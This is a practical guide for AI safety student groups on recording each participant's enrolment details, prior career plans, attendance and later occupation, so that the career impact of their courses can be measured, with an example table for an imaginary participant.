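Most student groups will never run a trial, but they can keep records that would let someone else include their group in one. A spreadsheet with one row for each person who enrolls would be enough. The entries below are for an imaginary participant.

| What to record | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name, lasting email address, degree and year; consent to follow-up | on enrolling | second-year, computer science; agreed |
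| Career plans and any earlier AI safety work | before the first session | "software job, maybe a master's"; none |
| Sessions attended | during the course | 6 of 8 |
| Main occupation, and how the group found out | two years after the course | master's student; her reply to an email |
| Main occupation, and how the group found out | four years after the course | researcher at a safety nonprofit; staff page |

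The group should record a personal email address for each participant, since a university address may stop working after graduation. It should keep everyone who enrolls on the list, including people who leave after one session. If the group turns applicants away, it should also keep a row for each rejected applicant who consents, with their application score or the result of the admission lottery.

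The question about earlier plans is the easiest one to forget, and researchers can't ask it later. BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact* explains that BlueDot could estimate the effect of its course only because the application form had asked about experience and career plans.

Before the first follow-up, the group should write down what counts as a safety career. One reasonable definition is paid work, at least half-time and expected to last six months or more, whose main purpose is to reduce risks from advanced AI. The group can report training programs, PhDs and other jobs at frontier labs separately, so that readers who disagree with the definition can calculate their own totals.

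The group should also report how many people it couldn't find. If 5 of 110 people are known to have safety jobs and 34 can't be found, the true rate is between 5 and 35 percent, probably near the low end.

Looking up 110 people at ten minutes each takes about 18 hours, or a weekend for two organizers. Remembering to do it is harder, because the people who taught the course will have graduated before the four-year check. The spreadsheet and calendar reminders should belong to an account that each set of organizers passes on to the next. Kairos could also send the reminders, since it already has regular calls with the groups it funds.
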